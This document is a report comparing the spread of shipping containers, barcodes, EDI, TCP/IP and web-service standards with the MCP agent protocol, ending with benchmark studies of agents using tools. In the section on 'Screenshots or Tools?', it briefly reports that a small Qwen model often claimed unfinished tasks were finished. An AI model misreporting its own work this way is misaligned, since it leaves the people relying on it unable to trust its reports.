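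Countries took up containers unusually fast. Rua counts a country as an adopter once it has built a container port, and by that measure half the countries in her data had adopted within 20 years of the Ideal-X. She cites estimates that freight railways took 79 years to reach the same share, cars 44, air freight 42 and trucks 35. Use within those countries grew more slowly. The share of general cargo travelling in containers rose sharply only after half the countries had built a port, and Rua infers that firms faced a fixed cost of switching even when the port was ready.

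Britain and Japan adopted containers faster than this average. Among goods suited to containers, Britain's containerised share rose from 20% in 1967 to about 80% in 1973. Japan's rose from 20% in 1970 to about 50% in 1973 and passed 80% later in the decade.

### Two ways to estimate the effect on trade

World trade grew about sevenfold in real terms between the early 1960s and 1990. To estimate the container's contribution, Bernhofen and colleagues used records of trade in individual products among 157 countries from 1962 to 1990. They identified the year each country first used a container port or rail terminal. Of these countries, 122 did so between 1966 and 1983, and the other 35 had not done so by 1990.

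In one of their methods, the researchers measured whether trade grew faster between pairs of countries that had containerised than between pairs that had not yet. A pair counts as containerised once both countries have container facilities, so Britain, which adopted containers in 1966, and Japan, which adopted them in 1969, became a containerised pair in 1969.

Their other method compares products. In 1968 the German Engineers' Society had classified goods by whether they were suitable for containers. If containers cause trade, then once two countries have adopted them, trade in suitable goods should grow faster than trade in the rest. A single equation covers both comparisons:

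growth in trade = a × (both countries have just adopted) + b × (both have just adopted and the product fits) + other factors

Here a is the effect of timing, and b is the extra growth for goods that fit in a container. The other factors include trade agreements and anything that affected all of one country's trade, or all trade in one product, during the same period. The full version also includes adoption in earlier periods to capture delayed effects.

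The researchers measured growth in logarithms over steps of about five years, so the effects of successive periods can be added together. For trade among 22 rich countries, the timing effect was 0.987 in the first period, 0.842 in the second and 0.766 in the third, a total of 2.595. Raising e to that power shows that trade after 15 years was 13.4 times what it would otherwise have been, an increase of 1,240%.

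| | 22 rich countries | All 157 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of adoption: cumulative effect after 15 years | 1,240% | 900% |
| Difference in growth before adoption | None found in the main test | 35% faster over five years |
| Containerizable compared with other goods: extra growth | 17.4%, within five years | 14.1%, five to 15 years after adoption |
| Difference in growth before adoption | None found in the main test | None found in the main test |

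The two methods give very different results because they count different things. Countries that adopted containers also rebuilt ports and railways, which may have helped trade in goods not shipped in containers. The timing method counts those gains as effects of containers, along with any unrelated growth that coincided with adoption. The product method removes anything that affected containerized and other goods equally, so it excludes the shared gains as well as the unrelated growth.

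An outdated list of products may also have made the product estimate too low. Some goods that engineers thought unsuitable in 1968 later travelled in containers. When Bernhofen and colleagues used American data from 2003 to remove these goods, the estimate for rich countries rose to 85% after ten years. In that version, however, trade in containerizable goods seems to have been growing faster even before adoption, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

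Trade growth before adoption is a more serious problem for the timing method. Across all 157 countries, trade between future adopters was already growing faster than trade between other pairs. Bernhofen and colleagues conclude that countries adopted containers partly because their trade was growing, so the 900% is a strong correlation but not necessarily an effect. Among rich countries, they found no such difference in their main test, but in one later check future adopters' trade had been growing more slowly. They therefore warn against treating the 1,240% as firmly causal.

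Another reason for caution is that the estimate rests on few comparisons. The study's list of adoption dates shows that all but one of the 22 rich countries had adopted containers by 1971. In 1972, the next year for which the study measured trade, the only pairs of rich countries still without containers were those that included Iceland.

Total trade grew only about sevenfold from all causes, so the 1,240% does not describe its growth either. The method gives equal weight to every flow of one product between two countries. The median flow was worth only $78,000, and many flows that small can grow thirteenfold without adding much to the total. The same method gives an estimated rise in trade of 68% over 15 years from a free-trade agreement, and of 194% from shared membership of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT).

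Bernhofen and colleagues think causal claims are more credible when they rest on the comparison between products. The 17.4% and 14.1% figures are therefore the better evidence that containers created trade, although they probably miss part of the effect.

### Freight rates and later estimates

*Transportation Costs and International Trade in the Second Era of Globalization* (Hummels, 2007) found that, despite the spread of containers, ocean shipping costs as a share of the value of the goods were not much lower than in the 1950s. Technology had improved, but increases in other costs largely cancelled out the savings. Fuel, for example, became much more expensive in the 1970s.

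Hummels suggested that the real gains might lie in better service, which freight rates do not capture. Figures that Bernhofen and colleagues took from a 1972 McKinsey report allow a rough estimate for trade between Europe and Australia. Containers cut the journey from 70 days to 34, which saved about £1 a ton on capital tied up in goods at sea. The cost of insurance fell from £0.24 a ton to £0.04. Together these savings come to £1.20 a ton on cargo worth about £60, or 2% of its value. This estimate leaves out the benefits of more punctual deliveries and fewer strikes, but savings of this size seem unlikely to have multiplied trade by 13.

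Official American data on freight costs start in 1974, when containers were already common. *Why Containerization Didn't Reduce Ocean Shipping Costs, At First* (Bridgman 2021) uses a government survey that began in 1965 to cover the earlier years. Freight fell from 10% of the value of US imports in 1965 to 6.7% in 1973, but most of the drop came in the first year, before containers were widely used in foreign trade. Rates barely moved from 1967 to 1972, and they fell least for the goods best suited to containers.

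Trade in those goods grew anyway, which Bridgman attributes to tariff cuts. Under an agreement called the Kennedy Round, GATT members cut tariffs between 1967 and 1972, and the largest American cuts were on manufactured goods, which tend to fit in containers. Lower tariffs may also account for some of the 17.4%, because the product method used by Bernhofen and colleagues allowed for GATT membership and for the worldwide growth of trade in each product, but not for how much each country cut its tariff on each product.

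Bridgman argues that containers did eventually reduce freight costs, playing a major part in the decline after 1973. Freight costs as a share of import value fell by 0.3 percentage points between 1967 and 1973 and by 2.4 points between 1973 and 1988.

*Shipping inside the Box* (Coşar and Demir, 2018) finds a clear saving in a much later period. It uses Turkish customs records for 2013, which show whether each shipment travelled in a container. Exporters still had a choice, since only 41% of Turkey's general cargo exports by sea, measured by weight, were containerised. Coşar and Demir used exporters' revenues under each method to estimate that containers cost more at the start of a journey but less per kilometre. At 10,400 kilometres, the median distance between countries, containers cut variable shipping costs by an estimated 16% to 22%.

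Their model implies that without containers, Turkey's exports by sea would have been 14% lower and those of the United States 21% lower, which means containers raised these exports by about 16% and 27%. These figures are much closer to the product estimates of Bernhofen and colleagues than to the timing estimates. The two studies cover different decades, but together they suggest that containers increased trade by tens of per cent rather than several times over.

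### The box and its agreed dimensions

All these estimates concern the use of containers, and none compares standard containers with incompatible ones. That comparison would be difficult because ISO's standard became available to every country at about the same time, so no group of countries built up international container traffic without it.

The early American services show how much a company could gain from a box of its own design. The first purpose-built container crane went into service in January 1959, two years before MH-5 agreed on any sizes. It could load a 40,000-pound box every three minutes, or 400 tons an hour, more than 40 times as much as an average gang of dockworkers. A company needed only boxes that matched its own cranes to gain this speed, and it could seal its cargo against theft without a standard.

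The standard let a container pass from one company's ship to another's train, and it let a port buy one kind of crane for every customer. Rua's results offer indirect evidence that this mattered. Firms used containers more when their country's trading partners in the container network were larger and richer. This network effect would probably have been weaker if each company's containers had fitted only its own equipment.

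Agreement on the corner fitting may have mattered more than agreement on length. Egyedi notes that equipment makers later built lifting frames that could handle boxes of various sizes. European road and rail companies also developed the swap body, a box wide enough for European pallets. Its dimensions differ from those of ISO containers, but equipment made for ISO containers can lift newer versions. If the fitting was the essential part, the closest equivalent for agents would be a common message format that lets each tool work in its own way.

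### Ports, cartels and dock work

The standard could have little effect until companies and governments had rebuilt much of the transport system. The first container ships were converted vessels that held about 500 TEU. Purpose-built ships then carried about 1,500, and from 1972 the largest could carry about 3,000. Ports strengthened their piers to support the new cranes and cleared land for storage. Larger ships stopped at fewer ports. In 1965, ships bound for Australia loaded at any of 11 European ports, but by 1972 three ports handled all of that trade.

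Newark and Oakland took business from the old ports of New York and San Francisco, and Tilbury and Felixstowe took it from those of London and Liverpool.

Shipping lines also had to start competing on price. They had long set rates through legal cartels called conferences. Former shipping executives told Matsuda and Otani that lines outside the cartels charged 20% to 30% less on the same routes. Sea-Land, the largest member, left the cartels in 1980, and the US Shipping Act of 1984 weakened them further. Freight rates fell sharply in the 1980s. Matsuda and Otani used statistical tests to date the turning point to 1980 or earlier on all six of the main routes.

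Dockworkers' productivity rose much earlier. McKinsey's figures for Britain and Europe put it at 1.7 tons per hour of labour in 1965 and 30 tons at container terminals in 1970–71. Productivity across whole ports rose more slowly because they still handled a lot of loose cargo. In the port of New York and New Jersey, where 31% of general cargo was containerised in 1970, tonnage per hour rose by 136% between 1966 and 1975.

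American dock unions expected the container to reduce work and struck repeatedly. They secured a large part of the savings for their members but did not stop its adoption. On the Pacific coast, employers agreed in 1960 to pay dockworkers in return for looser work rules, and a guaranteed income followed in 1972. From 1966, employers in New York paid enrolled dockworkers for at least 1,400 hours a year, even when there was no work.

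Bridgman calculates that if New York's productivity gains had gone entirely into lower prices, labour costs per ton would have fallen by 58% between 1966 and 1975. Under these deals, wages per ton fell by 45% after inflation, but benefits rose so much that total labour costs fell by only 14%. On the Pacific coast they fell by 37%, compared with the 65% expected from productivity gains. The unions could hold out for these terms because one union represented the dockworkers of each coast, so a shipping line could not avoid it by moving to a nearby port.

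The guarantees covered only existing workers, so their cost shrank as dockworkers retired. Bridgman links this to the fall in freight rates from the late 1970s. The cartels declined at about the same time, which may explain part of the fall. In both cases, containers had already made the work far more productive, but a group with market power kept much of the benefit from customers for a decade or more.

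### What carries over to agents

In both container shipping and agent protocols, companies first built connections that worked only within their own systems, and then a leading company gave its design away. Agreement came much faster for agents. Ten years passed between the first MH-5 discussions and ISO's published dimensions, but only four months between the release of MCP and OpenAI's decision to support it. Anthropic's whole specification became the common one, whereas the shipping industry adopted a version of Sea-Land's corner fitting but rejected its box.

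The container also reduced port costs, which were a large share of the total cost of shipping. Bernhofen and colleagues cite a 1964 breakdown of the cost of sending a truckload of medicine from Chicago to Nancy, in France. Port costs made up 49% of the total and the ocean voyage 24%. In the formula for deployment effort, the port share corresponds to an f of about 0.5, so free port handling would have cut the total cost roughly in half. The precedent supports the trigger claim for agents only if connecting tools is a similarly large share of the work of deploying agents.

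The clearest difference between containers and AI agents is physical investment. A port that bought cranes for the wrong fitting would have lost a lot of money, so agreement on one fitting removed a serious risk. Companies risk much less by choosing the wrong agent protocol. Agents can therefore spread faster than containers did, but less of that spread is due to the standard.

The same investment made the container hard to change. American delegates to TC 104 asked for larger boxes in the 1980s, and in 1991 the committee drafted a standard for a 49-foot box. It dropped the draft after a worldwide survey found that the gains would not justify altering ships, cranes, roads and railway wagons. MCP has been easier to change, as the removal of sessions showed.

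Agents also have better alternatives to the standard than shippers had. A language model can often write its own connection or operate a website built for people, while a crane in 1966 could not adapt itself to an unfamiliar box. The gap between standard containers and loose cargo is therefore weak evidence of how much MCP speeds up adoption.

The container's history suggests that some people will benefit from agents much sooner than others. Egyedi writes that road hauliers became easy to replace when containers reached Rotterdam. New firms entered the market, haulage rates fell, and the shipping lines drove harder bargains. A carrier that offers its bookings through MCP could end up in the hauliers' position, since an assistant can easily switch to a competitor. Like the shipping cartels, the companies behind the most popular assistants might be able to keep savings that would otherwise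 reach customers.

Rua's distinction between adoption and use applies to agents too. MCP servers correspond to container ports, and the share of a company's work done by agents corresponds to the share of cargo shipped in containers. For containers, that share rose years after the ports opened.

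## How quickly other interface standards spread

After their standards were set, retail barcodes, electronic ordering between firms, the internet's protocols and web services each took longer to reach wide use than shipping containers did in Britain, or never reached it. Something other than the standard usually determined how quickly they spread.

### Barcodes

In 1949, two American inventors applied for a patent on a machine-readable symbol for groceries, but no one wanted it. Gerena (2014), in *Reading Between the Lines*, gives two reasons: no machine could read the symbol reliably, and the industry had no common code for it to represent. Manufacturers and supermarket chains each had their own numbering systems, and a manufacturer that used the chains' codes would have needed separate stock for each chain.

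A committee of ten senior executives from across the grocery trade began work in August 1970 on a common code, which became the Universal Product Code (UPC). In May 1971 they announced its ten-digit number, with five digits for the manufacturer and five for the product. In April 1973 they announced its symbol, a pattern of bars developed at IBM. A supermarket in Ohio began scanning the symbol in June 1974.

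The barcode identifies a product but does not contain its price, so each store needed a computer file that matched numbers to prices, as well as scanners at its checkouts. An early system for a supermarket with several checkouts cost about $300,000 in 1982 dollars, according to *Upstream, Downstream* (Basker and Simcoe, 2020). Manufacturers spent less. They paid a one-time registration fee, which ranged from a couple of hundred dollars to just over $10,000, and then redesigned their labels. Many food companies had to change their labels anyway, because the US Food and Drug Administration introduced new nutrition rules in 1973.

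The consulting firm McKinsey had calculated that the system would pay only when manufacturers marked at least three-quarters of their goods and 8,000 supermarkets, about a quarter of the total, had scanners. Manufacturers moved first. By mid-1975 half the items in a supermarket, by volume, had a barcode, but only thirty stores were scanning them. A year later 4,412 manufacturers had registered, but there were only 78 scanner installations. By 1984 there were about 10,000, covering 8% of all grocery stores. The share among supermarkets was probably much higher, because the total includes many small shops. By 1989 barcodes were used for more than half of American grocery sales.

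Some of the delay came from outside the industry. Unions feared job losses and consumer groups feared wrong prices, and by 1976 six states required supermarkets with scanners to keep putting a price sticker on every item, which removed one of the main savings from scanning. Borrowing was also expensive, and early scanners had trouble with wet or crumpled labels. Adoption began to speed up around 1981, eight years after the industry had settled on the symbol. In other kinds of retailing, large buyers sped up adoption. Kmart required clothing suppliers to put a barcode on every item from 1983, and Walmart did the same from 1987.

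Barcode scanners brought small gains at first. Emek Basker estimated in 2012 that they raised a store's labour productivity by about 4.5% in the first few years. A 1999 PricewaterhouseCoopers study, cited by Progressive Grocer, gave a much larger figure, with savings of more than $17 billion a year in American retailing. That estimate may be generous, since the study marked the barcode's 25th anniversary under the title "17 Billion Reasons to Say Thanks". The two figures also describe different periods. According to Basker and Simcoe, most of the productivity gains from the growth of large retail chains came in the 1990s and early 2000s, after companies had spent years changing how they ordered and stored goods. David found the same kind of delay in factories that switched to electricity.

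Basker and Simcoe compared manufacturers that registered for barcodes with similar firms that had not, and found that employment at the registered firms grew by 10% in the year of registration and by another 10% over the next two years. The researchers suspect that some firms registered because they already expected more orders, and that others took orders from rivals without barcodes. Total manufacturing employment was fairly stable over the period. A company can therefore gain a lot by adopting a standard even when the economy gains much less.

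### Electronic data interchange

Electronic data interchange (EDI) lets one company's computer send an order or an invoice to another's in an agreed format. Several American industries began developing their own formats in the 1960s. In 1979 the American National Standards Institute chartered a committee, X12, to write a standard for all industries, according to Information Builders' *A Brief History of Electronic Data Interchange*. The standard fixed the layout of each document, so a computer could find the product, the quantity and the price.

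Every adopter still had to translate between that layout and its own records. It also had to agree with each trading partner which documents to exchange and what each side would do on receiving them. In *Electronic Data Interchange and Small Organizations*, Iacovou, Benbasat and Dexter report that joining could cost as little as a few hundred dollars, for software on a separate personal computer. Connecting EDI to the firm's other systems could cost more than $10,000. A supplier that bought only the cheaper software could receive an order electronically, but someone probably still had to retype it into the company's books.

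Schwandt (1997), in *Electronic Data Interchange*, reports that about 2,000 American companies used EDI in 1980 and more than 25,000 organisations in North America used it by 1994. In 1997, by one estimate, 100,000 American firms used it, only about 5% of the 1.9 million that could have. In the Netherlands the share was about 6%. Large companies joined first, so EDI's share of trade was probably much higher than its share of firms.

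Most companies adopted electronic data interchange (EDI) because a customer or supplier asked them to. Schwandt cites figures attributing 55% of conversions to such requests and 7% to cost savings. The three big American car makers demanded EDI from all their suppliers, and Wal-Mart later did the same.

van Heck and Ribbers (1999), in *The Adoption and Impact of EDI in Dutch SME's*, found a similar pattern in interviews at 137 small businesses, 54 of which used EDI. Among the users, outside pressure explained about 41% of the variation in how far they had adopted and integrated EDI, while expected benefits explained about 8%. The researchers also wanted to test whether the availability of a standard made a difference. That would have been direct evidence on the trigger claim, but their questionnaire did not measure it reliably and they had to drop it.

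The study also found no sign that firms with more integrated systems gained more, contrary to what Iacovou and colleagues had expected. But it covered only 54 users, all judging their own benefits, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

Large buyers had good reason to insist that their suppliers use EDI. *Business Value of Information Technology* (Mukhopadhyay, Kekre and Kalathur, 1995) estimated that EDI saved Chrysler more than $100 per vehicle, or $220 million a year. About $60 of the saving per vehicle came from better exchange of information with suppliers, and the rest came from preparing and sending documents electronically. A small supplier that used a computer only for Chrysler's orders may have gained little beyond keeping the contract.

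### TCP/IP against OSI

The internet runs on two protocols, known together as TCP/IP. The Internet Protocol (IP) addresses and routes packets of data, and the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) makes sure they arrive complete and in order. Together they let networks built on different equipment exchange data. Each site still had to install the software, pay for a connection and find a use for it.

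The TCP and IP specifications both date from September 1981. On 1 January 1983 the managers of ARPANET, the research network of the US Department of Defense, permanently disabled its older protocol, leaving only TCP/IP in operation.

Most governments preferred a competitor, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), which the International Organization for Standardization developed with an international body for telephone and telegraph standards. IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* traces the project to the late 1970s. The European Community, national telephone administrations, IBM and the computer maker DEC all endorsed it. According to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015), almost every government actively opposed adopting the internet, which they saw as a non-standard American technology. Even in the United States, the Department of Commerce required compliance with OSI and the Department of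 Defense planned to move to it, according to iiab.live's *Protocol Wars*.

Bucknall and colleagues attribute much of TCP/IP's success over OSI to how the two groups worked. The internet's engineers required a working implementation with each proposal and revised their specifications as people used them. OSI's committees tried to write complete specifications before anyone implemented them. They had to satisfy many competing interests, and the result was so complex that suppliers struggled to build products that worked together. By the early 1990s, many of the committees were using TCP/IP for their own email.

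The network engineer Noel Chiappa (2013), commenting on IEEE Spectrum's account, thought it put too much weight on the standards process. In his view, TCP/IP's head start mattered a great deal because someone joining the larger network could reach more people. The two explanations are compatible, since TCP/IP had a head start partly because its designers released software that people could use.

Governments can spread a protocol, as the Department of Defense did when it paid for TCP/IP and required it on ARPANET. But the department owned that network, and the software already worked. The governments that mandated OSI were asking their agencies to buy products that the industry could not yet make compatible.

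TCP/IP still took a long time to reach the public. The World Wide Web, which gave ordinary people a reason to go online, appeared in August 1991. The last restrictions on commercial traffic ended in 1995, fourteen years after the specifications were published.

### SOAP, UDDI and REST

Web services let one company's software use another's over the internet. In the early 2000s the main approach was SOAP, in which a program wraps each request in a structured document. A companion standard, WSDL, described the operations that a service offered, and other standards covered security and reliable delivery. In 2000, IBM, Microsoft and the software company Ariba launched UDDI, a public directory where companies could list their services for other companies' programs to find. Some people now hope registries will do much the same for agents.

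IBM, Microsoft and SAP closed the public directory in January 2006. Few businesses had probably needed it. A company that needs a new parcel carrier compares prices and checks references before anyone writes code, so it already knows where to find the carrier's service when its programmers start work.

SOAP lost ground to a simpler style called REST, which reuses the commands that browsers already send to websites, such as GET to fetch data and POST to submit data. Marro and Torr (2025), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, attribute the change to SOAP's complexity and say that REST's simplicity led Amazon, Google and Facebook to adopt it. A developer could try a simple REST service by typing an address into a browser.

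REST was easier to adopt partly because it specifies less. It does not set the names of the fields in a request, so one carrier can ask for a "zip" and another for a "postal_code". Companies could publish services quickly, but anyone connecting to several of them had to handle the differences.

MCP standardizes more than REST does, since it fixes how a client lists and calls tools. Each tool's author still defines the arguments, and the language model has to work out what they mean. If models do this well, MCP could spread as easily as REST did while leaving less work to later developers.

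### What quick adoption depended on

The table gives the dates for all these cases, and for the container as a comparison. "Wide use" is a rough judgement, because the available figures measure different things.

| Standard | Date of standard | Wide use | What held it back | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | 1968 (ISO's container dimensions) | 1973 in Britain | Ports, ships and labour agreements | 14–17% extra growth in trade in suitable goods |
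| Barcode | 1973 | About 1989 in US groceries | Cost of scanners, price-sticker laws | About 4.5% higher labour productivity in early stores |
| EDI | 1979 (committee chartered) | Not by 1997: about 5% of US firms | Cost of integration, too few partners | Over $100 per vehicle at Chrysler |
| TCP/IP | 1981 | Mid-1990s | Limits on commercial use, official support for OSI | No reliable estimate |
| OSI | 1984 (reference model) | Never as a full set | Complexity, few compatible products | None |
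| SOAP with UDDI | 2000 | Public UDDI directory closed in 2006 | Complexity, little need for a directory | No reliable estimate |
| REST | 2000 (description of the style) | Later 2000s, on large platforms | Different fields in every service | No reliable estimate |

Containers came into wide use in Britain five years after the 1968 standard, a much shorter gap than for barcodes or TCP/IP, because shipping companies had already used containers for more than a decade before the standard. Counting from first commercial use, containers took 17 years to reach wide use in Britain, and barcodes took about 15 in American grocery stores. MCP had no such trial period, so barcodes and TCP/IP are the fairer comparison.

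Having working products before the final specification clearly helped TCP/IP against OSI, but it does not guarantee fast adoption. Kroger, a supermarket chain, tested a scanner in one of its stores in July 1972, before the industry chose its barcode symbol, and companies had exchanged electronic orders for years before X12 existed. Both standards still spread slowly, because a working product can be too expensive for most companies that need it.

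The cost to each adopter explains the speed of adoption better than the standard itself does. In 1976 the barcode was already on thousands of manufacturers' products, because registering was cheap, while stores hesitated to buy scanners. Both groups had the same standard at the same time, so the standard cannot explain the difference between them. Costs differed in a similar way within a single firm using EDI, which could join for a few hundred dollars but had to spend more than $10,000 to integrate it. MCP servers take little work to write, so on this evidence they should multiply quickly. How quickly everything else spreads will depend on the expensive part of using agents, whatever that turns out to be.

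A dominant buyer can overcome some of the reluctance. Kmart, Walmart and the car makers could threaten to take their business elsewhere, and new barcode registrations clustered in 1983, the year of Kmart's barcode requirement. OpenAI's support for MCP in March 2025 had a similar but milder effect. It gave anyone who wrote an MCP server access to far more users, without compelling anyone to write one. Governments can also require connection by law, as they have with open banking.

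Pressure of this kind does more to get firms connected than to change how they work. Iacovou and colleagues expected it to influence whether small firms adopted EDI but not how thoroughly they integrated it. A large retailer could require its suppliers to accept orders from its purchasing agent, and many would comply within months. Those suppliers would decide separately whether to let agents handle their own stock and accounts, and the retailer has less interest in that decision.

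In none of these histories did the standard itself set off a sharp rise in use, as the strong form of the trigger claim holds. Barcodes come closest, since scanning could hardly have spread between companies without a common code. But scanning accelerated only years after the industry agreed on that code, when scanners improved and large retailers began to insist on barcodes.

Agents may not need that condition, since language models can often connect to a service without a standard. Marro and Torr welcome this but warn that such improvised connections can corrupt data without anyone noticing. A common interface could reduce such errors, but its main benefit would then be reliability, and the histories above show little about how much reliability speeds up adoption.

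### The standards nobody studies

These cases are a biased sample. Historians write about the container and the barcode because they succeeded, and about OSI because it lost to the internet. Most failed standards had no famous rival and left few records. Gerena mentions earlier groups that failed to agree on a grocery code, but they appear in his account only because a later group succeeded.

The bias toward recording successful standards weakens any list of what they have in common. Finding that every successful standard had a working product early on would mean little if most of the failures had one too, and no one can check that without records of the failures. The bias probably also makes standards look more powerful than they are, since historians are unlikely to write about a standard that changed nothing.

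American railways began putting coloured barcodes on their wagons on 10 October 1967 to track them across the country. By 1974, according to EBSCO, 95% of wagons had a label, but the equipment for reading the labels was bulky and expensive. The railways gave up the system in the late 1970s, so the number of labelled wagons had been a poor measure of its success.

Heikkilä and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on the effects of standards and that researchers usually lack data on what would have happened without them. They still take the wide use of standards as a sign that standards raise welfare and growth. Electronic data interchange (EDI) is a reason to doubt this, because a supplier that adopts it to keep its largest customer is better off than if it had refused, but might have preferred that the customer never asked.

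Even when a standard succeeds, the effect of the agreement is hard to separate from the effect of the technology. Stores that scanned barcodes also bought computers and changed how they managed stock, and Basker and Simcoe treat registration for a barcode as a proxy for this wider investment. The Chrysler estimate likewise measures the benefit of sending messages electronically, not the benefit of a common format.

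A better test needs a technology that stays the same while its interface changes. Basker and Simcoe cite a study of American railways by Gross that comes close. In 1886 companies converted 13,000 miles of track to a standard gauge (the distance between the rails) over a single weekend. The conversion did not make the trains more powerful, so it isolates the effect of compatibility unusually well. Gross found that a good deal of traffic moved from steamships to the railways.

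The effect was real and fast, but freight that moves from ships to trains is not new trade. Similarly, if companies replace custom connections with MCP, calls through MCP will rise just as quickly, even if agents do no more work than before.

### MCP and the early internet

MCP has spread very fast by the usual measure. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers in February 2026, about 15 months after the protocol's release. They say the internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of hosts (connected computers). On those figures, MCP spread about 16 times as fast.

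The result depends heavily on the starting date. The internet took two decades to reach that size if measured from 1969, when ARPANET had only just begun to operate and TCP/IP did not exist. Measuring from the switch to TCP/IP in January 1983 shortens this to about six years and reduces MCP's lead to a factor of about five.

The two networks also started from very different positions. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early internet was a closed community of academics working on defence infrastructure, when few people had a computer at home. MCP's developers could publish a server on an internet that already reached most of their potential users, and most of the services they wanted to connect already had an API. MCP therefore spread quickly largely because it builds on earlier standards.

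Host counts and server counts also measure different things. A host in the 1980s was a physical computer, often expensive and shared by many people, and someone had to pay to connect it. An MCP server is a program that a developer can write in an afternoon, perhaps with a language model generating most of the code. Ten people can each publish a server for the same calendar, and some of those servers may never handle a request from anyone but their authors. The word "potential" in the count therefore matters, and the results also depend on which code collections the researchers search.

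Even a perfect count would cover only one side of the market. In 1976, for example, the count of manufacturers registered for barcodes did not show that hardly any shops had scanners.

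## Tests of agents with and without standard interfaces

Researchers can isolate the effect of an interface more easily for AI agents than for barcodes or containers, because they can give the same model the same task twice and change only how it accesses the software.

### Adding tools to a screen

An agent that operates a screen receives screenshots and responds with clicks and keystrokes, so in principle it can use any program a person can. In *OSWorld-MCP*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) measured how much such agents gain from also having MCP tools. They used 361 tasks from OSWorld, an existing collection of everyday computer jobs, and assembled 158 tools for seven applications. The agent could only operate the screen in one condition, while in the other it could choose at each step between a screen action and a tool call. Installing an extension in a code editor, for example, takes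 at least four screen actions but only one tool call.

The table shows the results when agents could take up to 50 steps per task, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Success, screen only | Success, screen and tools | Steps, screen only | Steps, screen and tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 27.2% | 40.3 | 29.7 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.8% | 25.2% | 44.8 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 33.8% | 39.1% | 25.6 | 21.1 |
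| Seed1.5-VL | 34.0% | 38.4% | 23.8 | 23.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.3% | 24.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.9% | 14.8% | 30.5 | 37.2 |

Tools roughly doubled the success rates of two models that were poor at operating a screen, but added only three to five percentage points for the three that were better at it. Qwen2.5-VL hardly benefited. On the 250 tasks where reviewers thought a tool would save effort, its success rate fell from 12.3% to 11.7%, and it took eight more steps on average.

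Improving o3's ability to use the screen helped it more than giving it tools did. Jia and colleagues also tested Agent-S2.5, which combines o3 with a second model that locates items on the screen. Agent-S2.5 completed 47.1% of tasks without tools, while o3 with tools but without the second model completed 25.2%. Adding tools to Agent-S2.5 raised its success rate to only 49.5%.

The tools probably suited these tasks better than any ready-made tools a company would find. The researchers had o3 write code to solve OSWorld tasks and turned 72 working solutions into tools, though they later removed any useful for only one task. The experiment also had no condition in which agents used the same tools through a private format, so it measures the value of having tools without showing whether a shared format for calling them adds to it.

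### Having the right tools and using them

These results are for 2025 models. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Screenshots or Tools?*, ran 309 of the tasks on two versions of a newer but small Qwen model. Tools raised the success rate from 30.5% to 34.5% for the version that reasons in writing before it acts, but lowered it from 25.4% to 19.5% for the other version, which often didn't use the tools, got their names wrong or reported unfinished tasks as finished.

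Even the reasoning version called a tool in only 55 tasks, although 230 had a suitable one. Extra training made it use spreadsheet tools about ten times as often but did not improve its accuracy on new tasks. A company could therefore pay for an MCP server that its agents use rarely or badly.

In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues at ServiceNow, a business software company, tested much stronger models from early 2026. They set 729 tasks on three platforms: ServiceNow's own, the code-hosting service GitLab and the business management system ERPNext. One agent had ready-made MCP tools, another had a web browser, and a third had a terminal, in which it could type commands and run its own code to call the platform's API. The researchers later added a fourth agent with a single general tool that could send any request to the API.

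| What the agent could use | Success, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Cost per task | Success, Claude Opus 4.6 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made MCP tools | 32.9% | $0.51 | 39.2% | $0.58 |
| Web browser | 72.2% | $3.29 | 79.9% | $3.97 |
| Terminal | 72.7% | $0.56 | 78.7% | $1.22 |
| One general API tool | 73.5% | $0.15 | 79.2% | $0.25 |

The ready-made tools did badly mainly because they did not cover many of the tasks. No suitable tool existed for 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks. One agent, asked to order an iPad, found it in the catalogue but had no tool for placing an order, so it filed a support ticket instead. On the 444 tasks that every type of agent had some way to do, Opus still completed only 60.0% with the ready-made tools, compared with 78.8% from the terminal. Some tools let the agent fill in only a few of the dozens of fields that the API accepts.

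The larger set of tools had worse coverage. Opus completed 68.9% of the ERPNext tasks with seven general-purpose tools, but only 16.1% of the ServiceNow tasks with 83 narrow ones.

This result weakens the trigger claim, because MCP specifies how an agent calls a tool, but someone still has to write a tool that does the job. The result doesn't count against MCP as a format. The browser agent operated its browser through an MCP server, and a company could offer the general API tool through MCP too. Bechard and colleagues blame the narrow tools, which came from open-source projects, not the protocol.

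### The same actions in two formats

To test the format itself, researchers have to keep the available actions identical. Shi, Pang and Li (2026) did this in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, using a simulated household, online shop and science laboratory. They offered each action either as an MCP tool or as a typed command, and ran both versions through the same software.

MCP scored higher in eight of the 18 pairings of model and setting, and typed commands scored higher in the other ten. The differences were sometimes large. Qwen3-14B completed 20.1% of the household tasks through MCP and 56.7% with commands, but in the online shop it scored 64.4 with MCP and 59.5 with commands. The two formats' scores were never more than four points apart for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the strongest model in the study. The format may matter less for stronger models, but one model is too few to establish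 that.

In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) compared MCP with the command line on a real service. Their agents had to find a reported problem in an online code repository, apply a supplied fix and submit it for review. The researchers counted input tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and that providers charge for. In 13 direct comparisons, agents used between 0.43 and 29 times as many tokens with MCP as with the command line, with a median of 0.93. Each approach failed in three of 19 runs.

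The agent program, which passes messages between the model and its tools, made a more consistent difference. With no MCP server attached, the highest token use among the seven programs was 28 times the lowest. The two programs that used the fewest tokens cannot use MCP, yet they completed the job in all eight of their runs in the main experiment. A standard agent protocol was therefore unnecessary for this job, though it was only one job and a good command-line program for it already existed.

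### Web pages and structured data

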